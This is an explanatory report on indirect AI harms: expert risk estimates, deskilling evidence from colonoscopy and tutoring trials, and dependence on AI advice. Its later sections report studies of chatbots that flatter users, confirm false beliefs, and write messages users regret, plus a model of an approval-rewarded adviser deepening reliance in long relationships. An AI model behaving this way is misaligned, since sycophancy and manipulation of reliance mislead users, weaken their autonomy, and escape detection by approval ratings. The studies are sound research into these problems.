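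The inspectors' case could fit at least four subdomains of the MIT list. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers dependence on AI. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" includes reduced appreciation of human skills, and a fourth subdomain covers declining quality of employment. None of the 24 subdomains is simply about losing a skill. Saeri and colleagues describe the list in one place as designed to be mutually exclusive, but elsewhere say that its makers put each risk in the most relevant subdomain without treating the subdomains as exclusive. The second description seems more accurate, since the inspectors' case could fit several subdomains.

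The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed also disagreed about who should act, depending on the subdomain. On overreliance, one blamed the firms that buy or license AI models, because those firms can ignore safeguards that work. On loss of agency, one held the user primarily responsible and another the developer. On jobs, one said developers are no more responsible for lost jobs than solar panel makers are for unemployed coal miners, and thought employers, unions or governments should deal with the problem. All four answers could apply to the bridge inspectors.

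The systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act would probably not apply, because judging cracks does not take the most advanced model. A separate part of the Act addresses excessive trust by requiring makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically. If that rule covered bridge inspection, it would help inspectors question the system but would not require them to be able to work without it.

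### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked experts which of the 24 subdomains of AI risk matter most. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

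For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective steps.

MIT FutureTech, which led the study, has published definitions of the levels, which run from negligible to catastrophic. Harm is substantial if it kills between 1 and 99 people or costs $1 million to $100 million, and severe if it kills up to a million people or costs $100 million to $10 billion. It is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs at least $100 billion. Other catastrophic outcomes include a global breakdown of truth and trust, and the worldwide collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest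 level that applied.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

Saeri and colleagues tabulate exact severity figures for the five most severe risks. The table below gives those figures for the risks most relevant here, and ranks or ranges for the others.

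| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Outside the top five |
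| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Outside the top five | Over 5% | 5–10% | 21.6% |
| Overreliance | 20th of 24 | Over 5% | 5–10% | 8th of 24 |
| Loss of human agency | Outside the top five | Over 5% | 5–10% | Outside the top five |

Power centralization is almost level with weapons, and the experts named pollution of the information ecosystem as a top concern as often as they named dangerous capabilities. The subdomains do not match the distinction between indirect effects and other harms, however, so these results do not establish that experts consider indirect effects about as bad as misuse. "False information" means AI systems that inadvertently produce falsehoods, which is mostly malfunction. "Power centralization" covers both a company that grows rich by selling a good product and a group that sets out to dominate everybody else.

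Overreliance is closer to a pure indirect effect, and its two ranks are far apart. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, since everyone could name top concerns but only self-declared experts rated severity. They also suggest that the severity scale may miss part of what worries people. The results cannot show which explanation is right, but the second is plausible because none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers skill or judgement. The bridge inspectors' loss would count as negligible until it led to a bridge collapse or a financial loss.

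The experts agreed more about who should act. They gave the main responsibility for nearly every risk to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. One objected that a regulator is responsible for AI risks only as a judge is responsible for crime, because its job is to hold other people to account. The experts considered AI users and the people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable.

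### How much weight the numbers can bear

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That holds for the kind of probability used in, say, dam safety, where engineers have records of past failures. But this 10% is an average of personal estimates, and they make clear that it summarises belief, not measured frequency. The experts study AI risk for a living, and some volunteered for the survey, so they may be more worried than other experts. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Forecasting tournaments produced far lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

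The order of the top risks is also uncertain. The 95% intervals for power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) and dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlap, and mean severity differs by only 0.05 points across the top five. The experts answered before the rapid advances of 2026, so their views may have changed.

The severity scale is a bigger problem, because very different harms share a level. A loss of $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths or the end of democracy everywhere. Saeri and colleagues accept that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial levels also leave a gap, so a loss of $50 billion counts as neither severe nor catastrophic.

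Some experts ran into this problem while answering. One wrote that AI scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently after spreading the $100 billion over five years. On that reading, at least one catastrophe was already under way in 2025, and a 10% chance of another is hard to interpret. Another expert pointed out that the scale would count a million software engineers earning $100,000 each losing a year of work as catastrophic, even in a future that was otherwise going well. The scale has no obvious place for a loss of ability that leaves incomes unchanged, such as engineers forgetting how to program while keeping their jobs and salaries.

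## Human skills when AI does the work

An engineer who forgets how to program while keeping her job and salary appears in no accident report and no unemployment figure. Her work may even have improved, because the AI writes better programs than she used to. To see whether she has lost anything, it helps to measure four things separately:

- performance with AI: how good the work is when a person and an AI system do it together
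- performance after removal: how well the same person does the work once the AI is gone
- first learning: how well a newcomer picks up the skill
- checking: how many of the AI's mistakes a person catches

### How good results can hide a loss of skill

In this invented example, an AI system drafts translations of contracts and a bureau's translators correct them. In the first year, the AI gets 20 of every 100 clauses wrong. The translators catch 16 of those mistakes, so clients receive 96 correct clauses. Five years later, the AI gets four of every 100 clauses wrong. The translators have grown used to good drafts and catch one of the four mistakes, so clients receive 97 correct clauses.

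| Measure | First year | Sixth year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct clauses per 100, translator and AI together | 96 | 97 |
| Correct clauses per 100, same translator with the AI switched off | 90 | 78 |
| Correct clauses per 100, trainee without AI after a year in the job | 70 | 50 |
| Share of the AI's mistakes that translators catch | 80% | 25% |

The manager probably looks only at the first of these measures and is pleased with it. The number of mistakes that reach clients is the number the AI makes multiplied by the share that people miss, so it can fall as the AI improves even if people are checking less well. Then a client sends contracts from an unfamiliar branch of law, and the AI again makes 20 mistakes per 100 clauses. The translators now miss 15 of them, when in the first year they would have missed four.

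Deskilling, strictly speaking, is the loss of an ability a person once had, as with the translators who do worse when the AI is off. The trainees never had the ability, which is harder to notice because nobody's performance goes down.

### Why skills fade or never form

Most skills fade without practice, and people practise less when AI does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave a human operator the rest, which is mostly rare, hard cases. The operator must therefore take over when something unusual has happened, using skills she no longer practises. Bainbridge also observed that the operators of her day relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and she saw no reason to expect the same skills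 in their successors.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an external aid instead of doing it oneself. A shopping list is a harmless example, but offloading sometimes removes effort that would have taught the person something. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a proposed "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who keep handing over a task get worse at doing it themselves and so have more reason to hand it over.

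Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by showing 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced got about 46% right and the least experienced about 20%. Skill gave some protection, so people who lose their skill will probably also become worse at checking an AI's work. But even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggested rating was wrong, which suggests that people can miss mistakes they are able to recognise.

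AI also weakens the incentive to train newcomers. Trainees have usually justified their pay by doing the easy parts of a job, such as reading through documents for a senior lawyer, and employers hand these parts to AI first. A firm that still trains juniors bears the cost, and a rival can then hire them away, so each firm would prefer that others train the experienced lawyers it will want in ten years. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes AI disrupting a similar route into open-source software, Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

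People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it, because they expect that it will. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". It is often sensible for the individual, since few people want to train for ten years for a job that will last five. But it makes the supply of skilled people depend on forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later, and would have been short of them if medical schools had followed his advice. The schools kept training radiologists, which shows that a confident forecast does not always make people disinvest.

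### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible polyps on the video during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied the colonoscopies that doctors still did without AI after they had started using it.

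The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp that matters most, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and because each period lasted only three months, the season could have affected the results.

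A newer and longer Norwegian trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Some of these doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same at the end as at the start. For the six experienced doctors, the rate changed little (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

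Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. But most doctors will keep using it and work without it only when it breaks down, which is closer to what the Polish study measured.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because a loss of 15 or 20% in the odds of finding a polyp would fit both, though the studies counted different kinds of polyp. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians even while it was switched on, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

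There is a little evidence that AI can have lasting benefits for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The comparison involved only six doctors, too few to tell whether the training or the doctors' talent explains the difference.

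### Learning mathematics and programming

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how AI affects people learning a skill for the first time. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in late 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

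KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought both tools were very successful.

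The tutor version gave hints instead of answers, but the researchers had also given it the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot of 2023 frequently got the mathematics wrong. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the hints rather than the accuracy, though the tutor version is often cited as proof that withholding answers solves the problem. The trial also covered only one school and four sessions.

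Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 adults who could already program. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

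The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers most need for checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unassisted group ran into more errors (a median of three, versus one for the assisted group) and had to fix them alone. They then watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
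|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The differences are striking, but the programmers chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The groups were also very small. Apart from the two people who averaged 86%, even the careful users learned only about as much as the programmers without AI. The experiment took about an hour, and nobody's job depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a worse effect than their chat assistant, since agents require even less of the person.

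### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The popular idea that chatbots weaken the brain rests on much less evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain move together. People in this group also struggled to quote their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who gave up ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity.

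In their *Comment on* the same paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They add that the researchers appear to have run up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how they corrected for chance findings, and that the paper reports one fourth-session result in opposite directions in two places. Even if the measurements are sound, lower connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or less motivation. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that other scientists also warned against reading too much into the experiment.

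Unsurprisingly, people can't quote an essay that a chatbot largely wrote. The first three sessions show offloading, meaning that people did less of the work themselves. Only the fourth session offers evidence on whether anyone became a worse writer, and it had 18 people divided between two groups, so the study should carry very little weight either way.

### Longer records and tutoring trials

An hour-long experiment with Trio is weak evidence about how skills change over a career. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily answer, and later did worse on supervised questions about them. This is consistent with the short experiments, although other changes in students' lives during those years may also have contributed. In a FutureEd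 interview about the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian calls the habit of skipping the thinking "cognitive surrender" and worries that it has spread to writing and science.

Other recent trials found gains. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. In half of the classes, teachers built lessons around the company's AI tutor for eight weeks. Their pupils scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an outside firm's test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The uncertainty interval is wide (0.03 to 0.49), and pupils who were already strong gained most. Google was testing its own product, but it acknowledged that the gain came from a package that included the teachers' planning, work in pairs and class discussion.

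Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, which they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. Pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics used Khan Academy, a practice website, with an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI, probably because they hardly used the tutor. The median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

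Studies of older students found either gains or no difference:

- In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), teachers designed their own uses of AI, and their students did 0.32 standard deviations better on exams that ruled out AI help, mostly on paper and under supervision.
- *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 students preparing for a test.
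- *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study.
- An economics lecturer, rojasc, in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, allowed AI in one of two otherwise identical classes for a semester and found no difference in grades.

Reviews of the subject also need care. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a Stanford team found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. That is an improvement on the 20 in the team's previous review, published in March, according to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026). Many of those 20 were short experiments on adults. Less careful summaries are far more positive. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier results on AI in education.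 All 39 were favourable, and the auditors found serious flaws that reviewers had missed.

None of this shows that AI is eroding skills across a whole society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it would be hard to tell. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't measure what those people could do without AI.

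### What separates helpful from harmful use

The best predictor of learning seems to be whether the learner still does the thinking that makes up the skill. In the Turkish trial, pupils who could get answers did worse than those who got hints. Schwartz reports that the Stanford review found students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work, though neither use always helped. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist Deming (2026) describes starting the year convinced that AI without guardrails harms learning and becoming somewhat more optimistic after reading more than 75 studies.

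When teachers offload work to AI, their pupils can be affected too. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, gave AI assistants to some of 193 teachers in a chain of private schools. FutureEd reports that pupils of the teachers given assistants became less motivated, and that test scores fell among those with weaker teachers. Sungu thinks teachers were using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own.

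Designers face a dilemma because people like tools that give answers, but such tools can leave them knowing less than if they had not used them. Tools that withhold answers are safer, but the Tennessee pupils mostly ignored one that was a click away. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried building the AI into exercises that pupils had to master before moving on. They found some gains on a later test, but these were only marginally significant. The better results in Sierra Leone and the 19 universities also came when a teacher decided how students would use the AI.

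That is a reason to worry about work, where there is often no teacher or exam. An employer pays for the finished program, and the programmer who has the AI write everything finishes first. Shen and Tamkin note that in call centres, consulting and legal work, less experienced people tend to gain most from AI. This gives the people with the most to learn the strongest reason to let AI do the job for them.

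### People have always given up skills

People have handed skills over to tools before, and the evidence on what happened to those skills is mixed. Parents worried about calculators, but in 2003 the mathematician Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of their use in schools and found that they did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills. The evidence on satellite navigation, which replaced paper maps, is less reassuring. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that heavier users had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way, although most presumably still reached their destinations in daily life. When 13 of the drivers were retested three years later, those who had used satellite navigation most had declined most. That is a very small group, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

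Losing a skill is often a fair trade, as the objection says, but the objection is weaker as a prediction about AI because calculators had features that made the trade safe. A calculator is almost never wrong, so nobody needs to check it. It does one narrow job, leaving the user to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. It also works without a network or a subscription. A general-purpose AI system makes mistakes that are hard to spot, and it can also choose the task and judge the result. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, and the comparison will be stronger if they keep teaching writing and programming too.

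### When a lost skill matters

A skill is worth keeping if people need it to check AI's work and their checking still adds something. If even a well-practised translator would miss the mistakes an AI still makes, for example, her practice no longer protects anyone. For some work, a computer can do the checking instead, as it can for mathematical proofs written in a suitable form. Human checking skills matter most where mistakes would do serious harm, people can still catch them and no other check exists.

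Emergencies are another reason to maintain human skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s. It started again in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. This recovery is encouraging, but the Navy still had books, instruments and older officers who knew how to use them. Not everyone needs to keep an emergency skill. A ship needs a few people who can find its position, and a hospital may need only some of its doctors to practise regularly without AI. But someone has to pay for that practice, which will look wasteful in most years.

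Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. A child who never becomes comfortable with fractions will struggle with algebra, even if nobody ever asks her to divide 3/8 by 2/5. In programming, people may learn to design large systems partly by fixing small faults for years. Nobody knows exactly which basic skills are necessary in this way and which are just traditionally taught first. This uncertainty is a reason to be more cautious about letting AI do the work for beginners than for experts, who have already used the basic skills to learn harder ones.

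People may also value a skill for its own sake. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but people still enjoy getting better at chess. Skills that people practise as hobbies are fairly safe, but those they practise mainly at work, as many carpenters and translators do, are less so. Few people will keep up a demanding craft in their free time once nobody pays them for it.

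### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the idea of deskilling to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she treats good moral judgement as something people develop by practice, like a craft. Someone who means well can still be clumsy at comforting a grieving friend, and gets better by doing it, noticing what went wrong and trying again. If technology takes over the situations that give people this practice, they may lose the ability to act well on their good intentions.

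One of Vallor's examples is care. A robot that looks after an elderly father may do it safely and patiently, but his son then misses much of the experience that teaches people to be patient and to tell when help is welcome and when it is humiliating. She also discusses weapons that select their own targets, which could leave soldiers with less practice in restraint. She doesn't think the outcome is fixed, and expects that some technologies could improve moral skill.

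No trial has tested her argument, and there are reasonable doubts about it. Nursing a parent exhausts some people and makes them harsher, and a son who no longer has to lift and wash his father may have more energy to talk to him. It is also unclear how far moral skill carries over from one part of life to another, so losing practice in one may do little damage elsewhere. The argument is strongest where AI takes over the difficult conversation itself. A manager who has AI write every dismissal letter, or a man who asks it what to say to his sister after a quarrel, may well end up with kinder words than he would have found alone, but he gets less practice at working out what another person needs to hear.

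## Personal judgement and dependence on AI advice

Relying on AI advice can reduce a person's autonomy even when it doesn't reduce their skills. Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own beliefs and values and to act on them. Bengio and colleagues divide it into authenticity (having values and motives that do not come from manipulation or deception), agency (having the freedom and opportunity to act on them) and competence (being able to understand, plan and control oneself). Only competence has much to do with skill. A man who asks a chatbot what to say to his sister after a quarrel may be able to write to her himself, but if he then sends her a message he doesn't mean, he has lost some autonomy.

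A person can keep every skill and still lose autonomy. For example, a bookkeeper might complain about her brother for a year to a chatbot that always takes her side. She might come to believe, falsely, that he cheated her over their mother's will, and stop answering his calls. She could still read a contract or argue a case as well as before, but she would be acting on a false belief that the chatbot helped create.

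Someone can also look dependent on a chatbot because they message it often, yet still make their own decisions. Suppose a widower asks a chatbot about everything, from how long to boil lentils to whether he should sell his house. It recommends selling, for sound financial reasons. He considers them but decides to stay, because he would rather be poor and near his friends.

### Disempowerment and deference

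Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure such losses in real conversations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his, or his actions conflict with his values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure him into ranking jobs above wildlife when he doesn't really think that. Or he might know what he thinks but have no time, and let the AI write a public comment that misstates his position.

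Sharma and colleagues treat deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, values that are not the person's own, or actions the person would not endorse. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to hand authority to somebody else, without necessarily being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues apply the same test to the loss of a skill.

The definition is broad because any false belief counts. Under it, the traveller whom a chatbot misled about the last train was disempowered, though most people would call that a malfunction. The parts about values and actions are closer to what people usually mean by losing autonomy.

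### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. These ratings describe the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does next. The researchers separately looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

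| Possible harm | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

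Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

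The AI distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with people and rarely by making things up. Users asked it to confirm a suspicion, it did, and they drew further conclusions from its answer. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages for people to send and told them how long to wait before sending them. Some users sent such messages and immediately regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

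In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average where users had acted against their own values, presumably because many of them regretted it. But it stayed above average where users had come to believe something false. They probably did not know it was false, so a company that relies on ratings would not detect the problem.

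Companies often use such ratings to train a "preference model", a program that scores possible answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues checked whether one such model rewards disempowering answers. Choosing answers by its score did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The incentive is therefore probably weaker than the raw ratings suggest, but this training did not remove the problem.

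The study has several other limits. It covers one company's users, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Their ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Disempowering potential rose over the year before December 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or the users had. The study also doesn't compare AI advice with human advice, and a friend who hears one side of a break-up may also call the other person a narcissist.

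### A model of growing reliance

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, but people return to the same adviser for months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models such a relationship mathematically. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an AI for directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. In the model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time and otherwise does what they would have done without it. The adviser's messages can raise that fraction, and it can fall again when they stop raising it.

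Oberman measures the resulting loss as

Dis = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser)]

Here V(alone) is what the original person could have achieved without an adviser. E[V(with adviser)] is what he can now expect to achieve on average, judged by his original goals.

Suppose a man wants to learn Portuguese over 100 evenings, and each evening of useful study earns one point. Alone, he would earn 80 points, because he would get stuck on 20 evenings. Instead, he follows a chatbot's suggestions on 25 evenings and studies alone on the other 75, earning 60 points from those 75 at his usual success rate.

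- If the chatbot always suggests a film, the 25 evenings earn nothing. His total is 60, so Dis = 80 − 60 = 20.
- If the chatbot always gets him unstuck, the 25 evenings earn 25 points. His total is 85, so Dis = 80 − 85 = −5, and he is better off than he would have been alone.

He relies on the chatbot equally in both cases, so the index does not count reliance itself as a harm. But Oberman also tracks how many points a person is sure of whatever the adviser says. That is 60 with either chatbot, because the helpful one could start recommending films tomorrow. The man with the helpful chatbot has given up 20 points of security for help that is currently worth 25.

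An AI adviser may have a reason to increase reliance even if nobody designed it to. Oberman assumes that the AI is rewarded for approval, and that people who rely on it more also approve more. The AI can then gain approval over time by sending a slightly less useful message that deepens reliance. In his numerical example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately and raises it by at most 0.01 in each later round, with later rounds counting for less. The later gains never make up for the initial loss if the relationship starts afresh every 15 rounds, but they can if it does so every 16 rounds.

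Those numbers are arbitrary, but they show why testing single answers is not enough: the same system with the same reward can be harmless in short sessions and manipulative in long ones. Erasing the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive to manipulate, but users then lose the convenience of advice tailored to them. A firm limit on how far people follow the advice would cap the loss of security, but it is hard to see who could enforce one.

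The biggest omission is that goals themselves can change. Suppose a year of conversation convinces the man that he never cared about Portuguese. Scoring him by his old goals counts any change of heart as a loss, even a wise one, while scoring him by his new goals shows no loss, even if the chatbot manipulated him. Oberman leaves this problem for future work, and it is arguably the hardest part of autonomy to measure. He also leaves out how unaided skills fade, and people who use advice to form their own plan, as the widower did when he kept his house.

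Some evidence suggests that repeated use changes how people see an adviser. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some had a chatbot that used their earlier conversations or questionnaire answers, and others had one with no information about them. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. This fits Oberman's picture, although five days is short and people may feel close to an adviser without obeying it. People also do not follow all advice. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

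### Flattering answers

An AI can win approval more easily by agreeing with people than by slowly building their reliance on it. Sycophancy is excessive agreement, flattery or validation of users by AI systems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The comparison with human judgement is a little unfair here, because this selection guaranteed that the human rate would be zero.

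In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who got flattery rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to these judgements. Cheng and colleagues suggest in a 2025 preprint that one reason for the effect is that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

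The experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked who later apologised. They compared two chatbots, so they cannot show that asking a chatbot is worse than asking nobody. But participants trusted the flattering version more and were keener to use it again, which is consistent with the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues found.

The effects may also build up over time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of one three-week study, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between AI response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, even though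 they did not think its advice was better.

Sycophancy is partly a malfunction, because engineers can train a model to be franker. It is also partly an indirect effect, because a franker chatbot may lose users to its rivals, as a less absorbing companion app would.

### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots for emotional company, often in the role of a friend or romantic partner. Bengio and colleagues report that some have tens of millions of active users. They cite a survey of 404 regular users in which the most common motives were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of companionship. People also grow attached to ordinary chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about a million people at the time, show signs of heightened emotional attachment.

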